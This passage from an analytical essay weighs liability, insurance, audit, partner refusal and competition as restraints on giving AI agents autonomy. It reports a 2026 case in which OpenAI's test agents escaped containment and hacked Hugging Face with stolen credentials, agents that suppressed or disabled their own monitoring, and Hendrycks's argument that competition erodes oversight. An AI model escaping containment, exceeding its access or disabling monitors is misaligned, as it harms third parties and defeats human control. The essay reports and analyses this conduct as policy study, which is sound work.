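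Under negligence law, a careful company may not be liable for some of the harm its AI agents cause, so that harm would not count in its L. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties.

### Insurance

Insurance made autonomy easier where insurers had past claims to study, as with Waymo's cars, or where a developer could define the task narrowly enough to offer an indemnity, as with IDx-DR. Few agents meet either condition. The payment agent comes closest, because insurers have long experience of clerical errors and fraud. But insurers do not know whether an agent makes the same mistakes as a clerk.

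More losses could help fill that gap. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that 57.1% of companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue had incidents or losses involving malicious bots and AI agents. That figure combines simple bots with agents and is weak evidence of how often a company's own agent goes wrong. A claims record also becomes outdated quickly when a company replaces its model during the policy year.

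Insurers will probably influence the use of AI agents through exclusions, payout limits and required tests. There is less reason to expect that they will lead companies to keep a person approving individual actions. No deployer is known to have added a human reviewer because of an AI exclusion, and a company that can afford its own losses can go without insurance.

### Audit

Audit is the restraint most likely to carry over to the payment agent. Whether a clerk or an agent makes the payments, auditors return every year and can report a weak control before the company has lost any money. A listed company will almost certainly still have to show that someone authorized the spending and that its controls work.

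Managers' approval of payments is less certain to last, but they will probably keep approving the largest ones because checking those costs little. Suppose a company pays 10,000 invoices a year, and the largest 5% account for 80% of the money. If each check costs $2, managers can check those 500 invoices for $1,000, compared with $20,000 for all of them. Managers are less likely to keep approving small payments, since audit rules do not require them to.

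An agent that writes experimental code would normally fall outside the audit, unless the code reached a system used for financial reporting.

### Refusal by customers and partners

PACCAR could insist on an observer because Aurora needed its cooperation, and anesthesiologists could block Sedasys because hospitals needed them on standby. Both also knew when a person was absent. A website's owner may not be able to tell an agent from a person, and American courts are still deciding what owners can do when they discover that a visitor is an agent.

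Amazon tried to keep out the AI company Perplexity's agent, which shops for users. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter and, on March 9, 2026, won a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. Patel explains in *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* that under this ruling a user's permission did not override a merchant's express prohibition.

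The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction on August 4. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal and Californian computer fraud laws. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2026) notes that the case went back to the lower court. The decision does not require Amazon to serve agents, and Amazon might still block them technically or rely on its contracts with users.

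Like the anesthesiologists, Amazon had commercial reasons to object. Perplexity argued that Amazon was suppressing a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling. A partner with commercial motives may keep refusing no matter how reliable the agent becomes.

A partner's refusal to deal with an AI agent will probably remain a restraint where the partner controls something the deployer cannot easily replace. A bank, for example, could demand that an employee confirm any change to a supplier's account number. Suppliers have much less reason to care whether a person or an agent sent their money. Ordinary customers do little to restrain agents they do not notice.

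### Inside an AI laboratory

A laboratory that uses agents to write its own code avoids most of these pressures. It both develops and deploys the agents, so no vendor can set the terms of use. Customers buy the finished model and do not approve the work behind it. An insurer might cover the company as a whole but does not approve each use. Liability is the main restraint left, and it depends on outsiders discovering that an agent has harmed them.

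An outside company did suffer such harm in July 2026, although the agents were being tested rather than doing everyday coding. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to PYMNTS, California alleges that 700 agents carried out 17,600 actions over two and a half days.

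The attack's 17,600 actions averaged one every 12 seconds. At ten seconds each, people could have read them all in about 49 hours of work, but they would not have known in advance which ones to read. If a laboratory runs 1,000 agents and each takes one action a minute, spending ten seconds on every action would require 167 people working continuously. A laboratory could more realistically require approval only when an agent tries to use a credential or reach an outside network.

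A person on the loop would cost less but would depend on working alerts. Boone reports that in the fall OpenAI found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Knight Capital's employees received 97 emails and ignored them, whereas a person supervising such agents might never receive an alert.

PYMNTS notes that when a laboratory's agents break into another company, the victim pays for the cleanup. Unless Hugging Face recovers its cleanup costs from OpenAI, they do not enter OpenAI's L. If Hugging Face sued in California, section 1714.46 would prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but OpenAI could still argue that it had not foreseen the attack. Each further incident would make that argument harder. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state alleges more than 80 escapes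 from containment.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, four months after the company disclosed the break-in. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance. He wants a court to make the company change those practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

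If California wins, a laboratory's L could include lost profits as well as damages, which would give it a strong reason to contain agents better. But the case may take years, and the laboratory gains from faster research immediately. Laboratories will probably respond to liability by investing in isolation and monitoring. Liability is unlikely to make them keep a person approving each action of a coding agent, and insurers, auditors and customers currently put little pressure on them to do so.

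### Where companies gave up control readily

Looking only at companies that held machines back would make restraint seem more common than it is. Social media platforms let software remove many posts without a person checking first. American law gives them little reason to do otherwise. Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and Darrow's *The Agentic Liability Shift* reports that courts have let a platform keep this immunity when it moderates with AI, in cases such as *Ryan v. X Corp.*

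Content moderation also involves huge volumes and decisions that a platform can often reverse. Suppose software judges a million posts a day and gets 1% of them wrong. Having people review each post for ten seconds at $20 an hour would cost about $55,600 a day. If they corrected 80% of the errors, review would pay for itself only if each error they corrected would have cost the platform at least $7 or so on average. A wrongly deleted holiday photo costs much less than that, because the platform can restore the photo and owes no damages. The platform can save human review for appeals and for posts that could cause serious harm or a scandal.

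Darrow points out that the legal immunity does not cover promises a company's own agent makes. The payment agent therefore cannot rely on the protection that made automated moderation cheap.

Trading firms and programmers also stopped requiring human approval for each action, though they had no comparable immunity. They relied instead on safeguards such as order limits, automated tests and the ability to restore earlier code. Human approval disappeared most readily where reviewing each action took a lot of work and another safeguard could limit the damage from an error.

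### Does competition reward handing over control?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects restraints to erode. In his scenario, human overseers would at first check an AI's output carefully, but companies would remove oversight "in the name of efficiency" after months or years without a correction. Companies would then give AIs vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and control over other AIs. Companies that resisted these changes would lose to competitors.

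In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to improve quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change. They think institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. The paper builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet.

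Whether review puts a company at a competitive disadvantage depends largely on who pays for errors. Suppose two rival companies each handle 10,000 cases. One pays $20,000 for review and makes 10 errors. The other skips review and makes 50. Each error causes $1,000 of harm.

| Who pays for errors | Total cost with review | Total cost without review |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays for all the harm | $30,000 | $50,000 |
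| The company pays for 30% of the harm | $23,000 | $15,000 |

In the first row, the careful company can undercut its rival. In the second, it loses an advantage of 80 cents per case, even though its rival causes five times as many errors. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where the harm falls on outsiders who cannot recover their losses, as may happen with an AI laboratory.

Some of the evidence from coding fits Hendrycks's account. Anthropic stopped asking Claude Code users for most approvals by default, and people reviewed a shrinking share of changes at the software company that set out to double its output. But in both cases an automated check took over some of the work, and the available measures of harm did not get worse. Hendrycks also presents his scenario as hypothetical, and the history he cites, from the chess program Deep Blue to large language models, concerns how developers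 build AI rather than how companies supervise it.

The car industry fits his prediction less easily. Mercedes and BMW faced plenty of competition, but it favored their supervised systems, which were cheaper and more useful despite having less autonomy.

Kapoor and colleagues' account fits hospitals and trucking better than coding. Aurora needed 14 months and a different truck to remove its observer, and a physician at Leiden's hospital still checks X-rays that ChestLink has cleared. Coding is a problem for their view because a vendor can change a default for thousands of companies at once, before any of them has reorganized its work. They partly explain this by pointing to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones, since code is easier to test than most work. In their own trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers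 that leading agents produced.

A restraint can slow change without lasting, and Kapoor and colleagues do not want every restraint to last. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of progress. Their argument is about how fast autonomy spreads and Hendrycks's is about the direction of change, so both could be right about the same company.

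Restraints are most likely to survive competition when they apply to every competitor. A listed company gains little by dropping its payment controls, because its listed rivals face the same audit rules. A laboratory that voluntarily slows its agents can't count on its rivals doing the same. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by American senators to make both makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when someone misuses the models. If such a law also covered a laboratory's own agents, a careful American laboratory would have less to fear from a careless American rival, though it could still fall behind laboratories abroad.
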